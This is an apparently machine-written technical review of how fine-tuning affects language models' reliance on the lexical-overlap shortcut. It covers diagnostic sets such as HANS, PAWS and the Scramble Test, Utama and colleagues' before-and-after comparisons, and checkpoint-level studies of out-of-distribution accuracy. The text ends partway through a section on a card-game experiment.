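# Shortcut reliance in early and late fine-tuning checkpoints of language models

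## Fine-tuning stages, shortcuts and the tests that reveal them

Shortcut reliance is a trained model's dependence on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but is not what the task is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the use of simple decision rules that are not robust. One much-studied cue in language models is word overlap. A model meant to judge whether one sentence follows from another may only check whether the two contain the same words. Because that check often gives the right answer on the training data, it also does well on a test set from the same source, so ordinary test accuracy reveals little about whether the model depends on it. The dependence can also change a great deal during training while ordinary accuracy hardly changes, and studies disagree on whether it grows or shrinks.

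### Pretraining, fine-tuning and checkpoints

The models in these studies are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, typically by predicting hidden words. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples of one task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model of that name, which became a standard subject for research on shortcuts. Its base version has 110 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture, was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

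Fine-tuning updates a model's weights in steps. At each step, the model labels a small batch of examples, a loss function measures its errors, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, and a benchmark score usually describes a single checkpoint.

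The number of steps in an epoch depends on the dataset and the batch size. MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs used throughout this literature, has 392,702 training examples, so one epoch takes about 12,300 steps with batches of 32. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) fine-tuned their models for three epochs, which comes to nearly 37,000 steps at that batch size.

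### A new output layer or a prompt

A pretrained model produces probabilities for words, but a classification task needs labels. The standard solution is to add a new output layer, or classifier head, which computes one score per label from the model's internal summary of the input. The head is not pretrained. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, drew its starting weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. Before the first update step, the answers are therefore close to arbitrary, however much the layers underneath have learned about language, and their accuracy is not informative.

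The alternative is to use a prompt, as Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They rewrote each sentence pair as a single text made up of the first sentence, a question mark, a gap, a comma and the second sentence. The model fills the gap, and the probabilities it gives to "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" serve as its scores for the three labels. The weights that produce these words come from pretraining, and fine-tuning adjusts them without adding new ones. Of the two methods, only the prompt therefore allows a meaningful zero-shot score, which is measured before any fine-tuning on the task.

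Prompts are also useful when labelled examples are scarce. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) combined prompt-based fine-tuning with an automatic search for good prompts and a few worked examples in the input. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 11% on average.

A zero-shot score still needs care, because it reflects both how well the model judges the sentences and any preference it has for one answer word. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis scored recent open-weight models on MNLI from a prompt alone. OLMo 3 32B reached 89.3%, a little above the 87.8% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, so by late 2026 a zero-shot starting point need not be low. Muse Glimmer 30B reached only 67.2%, which they attribute to its bias towards one answer.

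### Sentence pairs and the overlap rule

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs based on image captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs and covers ten genres of written and spoken English. MNLI's pairs divide evenly among the three labels, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), so random guessing scores about 33%.

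Paraphrase identification is a simpler task with two labels, one for sentence pairs that mean the same thing and one for pairs that do not. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.

In both tasks, a model can rely on the lexical-overlap heuristic, the rule that two texts made of the same words entail or paraphrase each other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates it with two premises for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." Under the rule, both "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" entail the hypothesis, but only the first actually does.

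The word-overlap cue is equally strong in both pairs. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) measures overlap as the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. The hypothesis has four distinct words (the, actor, paid, judge), and both premises contain all four, so the overlap is 4/4 for both pairs. The pairs differ only in word order, so a model that ignores word order must get one of them wrong.

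Models pick up the rule because it often gives the right label in the training data. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, ranked the pairs in SNLI by word overlap and looked at the top 1,000. Of these, 50.8% were entailments, 40.7% neutral and only 8.5% contradictions, whereas each label makes up a third of the whole dataset. Entailment is therefore the best single guess for a high-overlap pair in SNLI, and contradiction is unlikely. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues also found far more training pairs that support the heuristic than pairs that contradict it. They explain that if a rule gives the right output most of the time, the loss function provides little incentive to learn anything better.

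### HANS, PAWS and the Scramble Test

Researchers expose such a shortcut with a diagnostic set, a test set in which every example contains the cue but the cue gives the right answer on only some of them. Examples are called consistent when the shortcut gives the right answer and inconsistent when it gives the wrong one. Each of the three training sets has a matching diagnostic set.

Researchers usually test models trained on MNLI with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper. HANS tests for the lexical overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it. A model using the subsequence heuristic predicts that a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced." A model using the constituent heuristic predicts that a premise entails any complete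 grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept."

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half consistent with the heuristics and half inconsistent. They also ruled out some other explanations for failure. They paired nouns and verbs so that every sentence is plausible, which prevents a model from solving the task by comparing how plausible the sentences are. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical patterns a template needs. Crowd workers scored 75% on the consistent half, where the answer is entailment, and 77% on the inconsistent half, so the inconsistent examples are not harder for people.

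HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for its sentences. A model trained on MNLI has three labels, so testing it on HANS requires merging neutral and contradiction. McCoy and colleagues first took the model's highest-scoring label, then counted it as non-entailment if it was neutral or contradiction. Utama and colleagues instead added the probabilities of neutral and contradiction and compared the sum with the probability of entailment.

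The two methods can disagree. If a model assigns 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, the first method gives entailment and the second gives non-entailment, by 60% to 40%. McCoy and colleagues found that the choice of method made little difference to their results, because their fully fine-tuned models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label. This may not hold for a zero-shot model or a very early checkpoint, whose probabilities can be much flatter.

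PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is the corresponding test for paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) used a program to swap words or phrases of the same kind in real sentences, and a language model to filter out unnatural results. One resulting pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. Swapping mostly yields non-paraphrases, so for sentences from Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues added pairs made by translating a sentence into German and back, which mostly yields paraphrases.

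They did not do this for the Quora questions, on which the translation models performed poorly. As a result, PAWS-QQP, the part of PAWS used with models trained on QQP, is small and imbalanced. Of its 12,665 pairs, 31.3% are paraphrases, and only 677 are set aside for evaluation. The full PAWS collection has 108,463 pairs, but a PAWS score for a QQP model is normally based on the 677 evaluation pairs.

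The Scramble Test, from Dasgupta and colleagues, is for models trained on SNLI. It consists of comparisons, with premises such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man." It has three types of premise-hypothesis pair, with 14,670 pairs of each type. Two types add or change a word such as "not" or "less". Utama and colleagues use the third type, in which the premise and hypothesis contain exactly the same words. The entailed hypothesis repeats the premise, and the contradicted hypothesis swaps the woman and the man.

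That makes the consistent half trivial. It also means a model can pass the whole test by answering entailment for identical sentences and contradiction for reordered ones. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that, on these pairs, such a rule can't be told apart from real understanding of the comparison. Failing the Scramble Test is therefore good evidence that a model relies on overlap, but passing it is weaker evidence against such reliance than passing HANS, where the entailed hypotheses also differ from their premises.

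### The heuristic gap

A diagnostic set yields two accuracies, one on the consistent examples and one on the inconsistent. Bandel and colleagues combine them into a single measure of reliance, here called the heuristic gap:

heuristic gap = accuracy on consistent examples − accuracy on inconsistent examples

A large gap indicates that the model does well where the shortcut works and badly where the shortcut fails. But the gap doesn't capture everything, as three hypothetical models illustrate. Suppose the diagnostic set is balanced, as HANS is.

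| Invented model | Consistent (%) | Inconsistent (%) | Gap (points) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Competent | 95 | 90 | 5 | 92.5 |

The coin-flipper has the smallest gap of the three, even though it only guesses. Its mean of about 50% shows that it does no better than chance, but the model that always answers "entailment" has the same mean, so the gap and the mean have to be read together. If the gap shrinks between two checkpoints while the mean rises, the model has improved on the inconsistent examples without an equal loss on the consistent ones. If the gap shrinks and the mean stays near 50%, the model may only have replaced a bad rule with guessing.

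A model that guesses can still have a nonzero gap. If it picks at random among MNLI's three labels, it answers "entailment" a third of the time. Under the first merging method, it therefore scores 33% on the consistent half of HANS and 67% on the inconsistent half, a gap of −33. If it instead gives each label exactly a third of the probability, the second method always produces "non-entailment", because the combined probability of neutral and contradiction exceeds that of entailment. The model then scores 0% and 100%, a gap of −100, though its mean accuracy is still 50%. A negative gap at the very start of training is therefore not evidence that a model resists the shortcut.

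Overall accuracy on HANS can hide a large gap between consistent and inconsistent examples. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and reached 84% on the ordinary test set. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, the same model scored 95% on consistent examples and 16% on inconsistent ones, a 79-point gap that averages to about 55%. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports a similar overall HANS accuracy for BERT, 52.4%, against 74.5% for RoBERTa-base. On its own, the BERT figure would fit random guessing just as well as an extreme gap between the two kinds of example.

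*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports accuracy separately on the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS and treats non-entailment accuracy as the key measure of robustness. Non-entailment accuracy is more informative than the mean of the two, though a model that never answers "entailment" would score 100% on it.

PAWS-QQP has more non-paraphrases than paraphrases, so overall accuracy is not the mean of the accuracies on the two groups. If the evaluation pairs have the same mix as the rest, a model that calls every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%, and one that never does would score about 69%. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT fine-tuned on QQP had 90.5% accuracy on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP, which is close to the score for calling every pair a paraphrase.

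The gap alone cannot distinguish a model that answers "entailment" because of high overlap from one that always answers "entailment". Every pair in HANS has high overlap, so both models get identical scores. Ordinary accuracy does distinguish them. BERT could not have reached 84% on MNLI by always giving the same answer, so its answers on HANS must depend on something about those sentences. This inference would be much weaker for a zero-shot model with a strong bias toward "Yes".

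### What "early" and "late" can mean

How the heuristic gap and accuracy on the inconsistent examples change between an earlier and a later checkpoint depends on how "earlier" and "later" are defined.

"Later" can mean more update steps, more epochs or more distinct training examples, which often but not always increase together. Utama and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 512 examples per label, or 1,536 for the three labels of MNLI, in batches of 8. At that size, an epoch is 192 steps and their longest run, nine epochs, is 1,728 steps. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned on all of MNLI for up to 20 epochs and tested BERT after each one, so their first measurement after training began came at around 12,300 steps. The nine-epoch run has less than a seventh as many steps as Tu and colleagues' first epoch and uses less than half a percent as many distinct examples. But it has more epochs than any run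 in the study by Bandel and colleagues, whose "late" checkpoint comes after six.

"Earlier" also means different things in different studies. Utama and colleagues start from the zero-shot model, before any fine-tuning. Bandel and colleagues use "early" to mean after one full epoch, when the model has already seen every training example once. If shortcut reliance rose steeply at first and then fell slowly, a comparison with the zero-shot model could show only an increase, while a comparison with the one-epoch checkpoint could show only a decrease.

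Utama et al. start with the zero-shot model, fine-tune it on labelled examples, and find that it then relies much more on word overlap. Bandel et al. and Tu et al. fine-tune on full datasets and continue after ordinary accuracy has levelled off. They find that further epochs improve performance on examples inconsistent with the shortcut.

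## The case that fine-tuning creates shortcut reliance

Utama and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence that fine-tuning makes a language model rely on a shortcut. They tested RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning to see whether using a prompt would keep it from adopting the lexical-overlap heuristic. The model has about 350 million weights, which is small by today's standards.

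The researchers fine-tuned on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label. With so few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones are sampled, so they drew five random samples of each size and reported the median. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was 0.00001, and each batch held 8 examples. Every run started from the pretrained weights, so the main results compare finished models trained on different amounts of data, not checkpoints from one run.

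### Higher test scores, lower diagnostic scores

The table compares the zero-shot model with the model fine-tuned on 512 examples per label.

| Training set | Ordinary test, zero-shot | Ordinary test, fine-tuned | Diagnostic set | Diagnostic, zero-shot | Diagnostic, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| QQP (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 |

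The MNLI and SNLI figures are accuracies. For QQP, Utama and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of the model's "duplicate" answers that are correct with the share of true duplicates it finds.

Fine-tuning raised all three ordinary scores by more than 30 points and lowered all three diagnostic scores, by 7.8 points on HANS, 22.2 on PAWS and 14.6 on the Scramble Test. Averaging the MNLI and HANS scores hides the HANS decline, because the average rises from 56.8 to 69.5.

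The drop on HANS looks modest because accuracy rose on the consistent examples and fell on the inconsistent ones. The change was largest on the lexical overlap subset, where median accuracy ended at 100% on consistent examples and below 10% on inconsistent ones, a heuristic gap of more than 90 points after training on at most 1,536 examples.

Models trained on all of MNLI end up with similarly low accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way and found an average accuracy of 9.5% on the inconsistent lexical-overlap examples over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Utama and colleagues also measured accuracy before fine-tuning. Without that measurement, such a low score could mean that the model never learned to use word order.

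### A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights

Utama and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys an ability learned from earlier data. On this account, pretraining gives the model some knowledge of how word order affects meaning, and fine-tuning overwrites it. They add that a small sample has few or no counterexamples to the heuristic, so the new data does little or nothing to preserve that knowledge.

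If the explanation is right, holding the weights close to their pretrained values should preserve some of the ability. They tested this by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = α · L_FT + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θᵢ* is its value after pretraining, so the sum grows as the weights move away from their pretrained values. The constant λ, set to 5,000, controls the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

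The penalty is a simplified form of elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes most heavily in the weights that matter most for the old task. Finding those weights normally requires the old training data. Utama and colleagues did not need the pretraining data because they used an optimiser from *Recall and Learn* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2020) that treats all weights alike.

The value of α rises during training along an S-shaped curve:

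α(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the step number, k is 0.01 and t₀ is 60% of the total number of steps. At first the penalty dominates and the weights can hardly change. At t₀ the two terms have equal shares, and after that the fine-tuning loss has the larger share.

The penalty weakens more over longer runs. Ten epochs on 512 examples per label of MNLI take 1,920 steps, during which the factor in front of the sum, (1 − α)λ/2, falls from about 2,500 to about 1. Ten epochs on 32 examples per label take only 120 steps, and the factor is still about 960 at the end. This may partly explain why the penalty helped most at middling sample sizes, such as 32 per label, and less with more data.

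The next table gives the results at 512 examples per label, along with two other comparisons. In one, Utama and colleagues froze the lowest 6, 12 or 18 of the model's 24 layers and fine-tuned only the layers above. In the other, they replaced the prompt with a new classifier head.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
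| Prompt, with penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Prompt, 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| Prompt, 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| Prompt, 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| Classifier head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

The penalty recovered about two-thirds of the loss on HANS and about a third of the loss on PAWS and the Scramble Test. It lowered scores by 1.6 points on MNLI, 0.6 on QQP and 0.5 on SNLI.

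Freezing layers worked less well. With 18 layers frozen, HANS accuracy was slightly higher than with the penalty, but MNLI accuracy fell by 7.8 points and the Scramble score got worse. With 6 or 12 layers frozen, only PAWS improved noticeably. So changing fewer weights isn't enough. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to predict who is susceptible to misinformation, provides a weak parallel. On one dataset, removing a shortcut cue changed 11% of a Qwen model's answers when the whole model was fine-tuned and none when only the head was trained. Most of the other differences were close to zero.

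The classifier head did slightly worse than the prompt on all six measures. Its results can't show a decline from zero-shot performance, because a new head gives arbitrary answers before training. As the sample size grew, models with a classifier head went directly from guessing on HANS to answering "entailment" for nearly every pair.

### Overwritten or unused knowledge

The penalty results fit the forgetting explanation, but they could also mean that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge of word order intact and merely teaches the model to answer without it. Keeping a model near its pretrained weights makes it harder for the model to learn any new rule, including a bad one, whether or not that rule would have erased anything.

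In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT fails on HANS because it never learned the relevant grammar in pretraining, or because it learned the grammar but MNLI has too few examples that require it. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI and labelled the resulting pairs as non-entailment. Adding 1,215 such pairs to the full training set raised accuracy on the inconsistent lexical-overlap examples from 28% to 73%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

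Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the added pairs. On examples with relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", it rose from 33% to 83%. About a thousand swapped sentences seem too few to teach BERT relative clauses from scratch, so it probably had that knowledge already. But accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%, which suggests that BERT lacked some of the grammar it needed.

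These models saw nearly the same training data as an ordinary MNLI model but could use word order at the end, so fine-tuning on MNLI doesn't have to destroy the knowledge. However, Min and colleagues mixed their pairs in from the start, so their experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge survives without those pairs. Testing that would require fine-tuning a model until it fails on HANS, then seeing how few examples bring the ability back. Utama and colleagues have shown that the model stops using the knowledge, but the evidence so far doesn't show that fine-tuning overwrites it.

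### More examples or more steps

In the main experiment, a larger sample also meant a longer run, because each epoch had more steps. In an appendix, Utama and colleagues separate the two by keeping the MNLI sample fixed and changing only the number of epochs, from 10 to 50 with 32 examples per label and from 1 to 9 with 512.

In both series, accuracy on the inconsistent HANS examples had already dropped by the first measurement, then stayed roughly flat however long training continued. That measurement came after 120 steps with the smaller sample and 192 with the larger, so these runs can't show how accuracy fell before then.

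They also compared the two samples at an equal number of steps, matching one epoch on 512 examples per label with 16 epochs on 32 per label. The model trained on the smaller sample still scored higher on HANS overall. They conclude that the number of training examples matters more than the number of steps, and suggest that a larger sample contains more pairs that favour the heuristic.

That seems right for this range, though the same number of steps can change a model by different amounts. A model may already label nearly all of 96 examples correctly by its sixteenth pass through them, in which case its loss is close to zero and further steps barely change the weights. A model on its first pass through 1,536 examples still has errors to learn from. The larger sample may be harmful partly because training on it changes the weights more, which would also fit the results with the penalty.

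The flat curves are also weak evidence about long training on a full dataset, since ten epochs on all of MNLI, in batches of 32, take about seventy times as many steps as the longest run here. An appendix to *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training BERT-base on MNLI for more than ten epochs significantly improves its HANS performance. The experiment therefore limits the claim against fine-tuning. It ties the growth of reliance to the first few hundred steps and to the amount of data, and gives no reason to expect that reliance keeps growing with every epoch.

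### Whether the zero-shot model really resisted the shortcut

One objection is that the zero-shot model had little robustness to lose. It may have been weak, or it may have tended to predict "non-entailment", which is the right answer on every inconsistent example. It would then look robust without being sensitive to word order.

The scoring method makes such a lean likely, because adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction favours "non-entailment" whenever the model is unsure.

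However, a preference for one label can't by itself produce the HANS score, because a model that ignores the sentences averages 50% on HANS no matter how strong its preference is. RoBERTa-large scored 62.6%, so its answers must have depended on the sentences in a way that tracked the right label. This is decent evidence that the model has some real ability, though not a great deal. Utama and colleagues also note that the zero-shot model did better on HANS than on MNLI, but guessing gives 50% on HANS and 33% on MNLI, so the difference means little.

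The model's lean toward one answer still affects how much of the decline should be attributed to the shortcut. Accuracy rose on consistent examples and fell on inconsistent ones, so part of the change was a shift from answering "non-entailment" to answering "entailment". In principle, the fine-tuned model could still assign higher entailment probabilities to true entailments than to other pairs, even though nearly all pairs now score above the cut-off for answering "entailment". But the model's high MNLI accuracy rules out a shift on every kind of sentence pair, and a shift mainly on pairs with high overlap is the same thing as relying on the shortcut.

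Results from a much larger model suggest how much the cut-off can matter. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) tested a model with 530 billion weights on HANS without fine-tuning it. With no examples in the prompt, the model strongly favoured one of the two answers. With two worked examples it scored 70.2%, and with more examples and an adjusted cut-off it reached 78.6%. The paper also found that the model relied on lexical overlap by default. Evidently a model can rely on this heuristic after pretraining alone, so fine-tuning can strengthen an existing tendency.

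Utama and colleagues got similar results with three other prompt templates, which were generated automatically and used different answer words, such as "Fine", "Plus" and "Otherwise" in place of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". Zero-shot HANS accuracy was between 61.3% and 62.0%, and it fell to between 52.7% and 56.0% after fine-tuning. A bias towards the word "No" therefore can't explain the result. A bias caused by adding two probabilities could still contribute, because all four prompts share that step.

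They repeated the comparison with three smaller or older models. Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the score after fine-tuning on 512 examples per label.

| Model | HANS | PAWS | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 62.6 → 54.8 | 51.8 → 29.6 | 64.7 → 50.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 58.1 → 49.9 | 41.5 → 26.9 | 56.4 → 48.5 |
| BERT-large | 55.4 → 50.0 | 33.4 → 26.3 | 54.8 → 49.5 |
| BERT-base | 55.9 → 50.1 | 50.8 → 29.1 | 49.9 → 42.6 |

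All twelve scores fell, but the three weaker models started only 5 to 8 points above chance on HANS, so they had little ability to lose. The sceptic is largely right about those models, and the evidence for a real loss comes mainly from RoBERTa-large.

The PAWS results are the weakest part of the evidence. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) report in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that 71.8% of the PAWS-QQP evaluation pairs are non-paraphrases, so a model that calls every pair a paraphrase would have 28.2% accuracy and an F1 of 44. Utama and colleagues put PAWS under the same "F1" heading as QQP, but the fine-tuned score of 29.6 is much more plausible as an accuracy, since a model that relies on overlap should be close to 28.2. If these are accuracies, the zero-shot score of 51.8 is about what random guessing would give, and 20 points below what a model would get by always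 answering "No".

The zero-shot score on QQP itself supports the same conclusion. Mosbach and colleagues give the share of non-duplicates in QQP as 63.2%, so calling every pair a duplicate would give an F1 of about 54, whereas the zero-shot model got 35.4. It was hardly doing the task, and its apparent robustness on PAWS probably owes more to guessing than to knowledge of word order. The later drop to 29.6 is still good evidence that the fine-tuned model relies on overlap, but it does little to show that the model lost an ability it once had.

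### Larger and newer models

RoBERTa is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and is trained to fill gaps in it. Most current language models are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. In the closest test on decoders, Mosbach and colleagues used prompts to fine-tune OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and measured accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

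In the smallest models, ordinary accuracy rose with more training examples while HANS accuracy stayed low, as Utama and colleagues would predict. In the larger models, HANS accuracy improved with more data. Pythia, another family of decoders, also improved with more data when fine-tuned on RTE, a smaller entailment dataset. Mosbach and colleagues attributed the disagreement with the earlier study to the size of RoBERTa-large.

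Model size is a plausible explanation, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Mosbach and colleagues used at most 128 examples in total, fewer than the 192 that Utama and colleagues used when training on 64 per label. They also removed the neutral examples from MNLI, although merging them with the contradictions gave similar results. For their main comparison of sample sizes, they chose the checkpoint with the highest HANS accuracy in each run. They saw the same trend when they chose checkpoints by ordinary accuracy, but with 16 MNLI examples the final checkpoint usually did poorly on HANS. Large models can evidently learn from a few examples without adopting the heuristic, but it is less clear that they would still avoid it at the last checkpoint after training on 1,536 examples.

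A search found no study that repeats the original design, with a zero-shot score and increasingly large samples, on decoder models from 2025 or 2026. Several recent studies cover parts of this design.

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* reports results for a similar sample size, 1,000 MNLI examples. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.9% on the consistent half of HANS and 39.2% on the inconsistent half, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1%. So models about twenty times the size of RoBERTa-large still have gaps of 61 and 54 points. However, their overall HANS scores, 69.6% and 72.2%, are higher than RoBERTa-large's score before fine-tuning. The paper gives no zero-shot HANS scores, so the gaps could have been larger or smaller before fine-tuning.

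Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, took Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI examples and trained them further on real or machine-written pairs. They expected machine-written data to raise MNLI accuracy and lower HANS accuracy. Both changes occurred only in the model that had started with 20,000 examples. HANS accuracy also dropped, though not steadily, in the model fine-tuned on the most MNLI examples. Because they used a new classifier head, their model with no MNLI training can't serve as a zero-shot baseline.

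They also built a deliberately biased training set, in which every entailment pair had full lexical overlap and no other pair did. Training on it drove accuracy on the inconsistent lexical-overlap examples towards zero. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a 7-billion-parameter decoder the heuristic if the data support it strongly enough, but ordinary fine-tuning data did not do so consistently.

The one recent study that tested its models before fine-tuning concerns a different cue, the supporting text supplied with a question. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, to answer questions with varying amounts of this text. Training with more text generally made the models worse at answering when the text was missing or wrong. In one subject area, the largest model answered 38.3% of questions correctly without text before fine-tuning, 48.1%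 after fine-tuning without text, and 38.8% after fine-tuning with the most text. This last model therefore depended more on the text than the one trained without it, but was no worse at answering without text than before fine-tuning.

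## Out-of-distribution accuracy that peaks early and then falls

Utama and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, and their measurements within longer runs began only after robustness had dropped. Other researchers have tested checkpoints throughout a run, and several found that performance on unfamiliar data improves at first, then declines while performance on familiar data keeps rising.

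In these studies, in-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn in the same way as the training data, such as the ordinary MNLI or QQP test data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data drawn differently, such as HANS. Every pair in HANS targets a known cue, but most out-of-distribution tests change several things at once, so a falling score on them doesn't show what went wrong. Some studies define a loss as a drop in accuracy, and others define it as a drop relative to what comparable models achieve.

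### A relative loss in image classifiers

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives an early account of the peak in image classification. Image classifiers nearly always do worse on out-of-distribution data, but by a predictable amount. A common comparison is between ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Across many fully trained models, accuracy on the first predicts accuracy on the second very well.

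Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

Here acc_in(f) and acc_out(f) are the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy of model f, and β gives the out-of-distribution accuracy that the trend predicts. To find β, Andreassen and colleagues converted every accuracy x to its log-odds, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and fitted a straight line. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2 the line is:

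logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896

A checkpoint with 75% accuracy on ImageNet has log-odds of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099. The line gives 0.9225 × 1.099 − 0.4896 = 0.524, which converts to a predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy of 62.8%. If the checkpoint scores 66%, its effective robustness is 3.2 points. If a later checkpoint from the same run scores exactly what the line predicts, its effective robustness is zero.

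| Invented checkpoint | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Predicted ImageNetV2 (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the run | 75.0 | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| End of the run | 85.0 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0.0 |

The model has lost all its effective robustness, but this loss is relative. It classifies 9.2% more of the ImageNetV2 photographs correctly than before, so the later checkpoint is still the better choice, even for photographs like those in ImageNetV2.

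Andreassen and colleagues found this pattern when they tested pretrained models after every epoch of fine-tuning. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then faded, while raw accuracy kept rising both in and out of distribution. Models that started from random weights never showed significant effective robustness, so it came from pretraining. Larger models and larger, more varied pretraining datasets gave higher peaks. On the ImageNetV2 test set, effective robustness had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

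A model can lose its effective robustness during fine-tuning even when it keeps most of its skill at the pretraining task. A small model pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a simpler image dataset, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. To test whether this forgetting explained the loss of robustness, the researchers mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data. The model then kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but retained no more effective robustness than before.

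At their peak, the pretrained models also got different pictures right than the comparison models did. The comparison models all misclassified about 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures, and the best pretrained model classified about 10% of those correctly. The researchers looked through all 237 pictures that it got right and saw no pattern. Nobody has traced what the model does differently in mid-run to a particular cue.

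### An absolute loss on a card game

In language models, out-of-distribution accuracy itself can fall. The most detailed evidence comes from *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game called General Points. The model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Every training prompt includes the rule that the jack, queen and king count as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they count as 11, 12 and 13.

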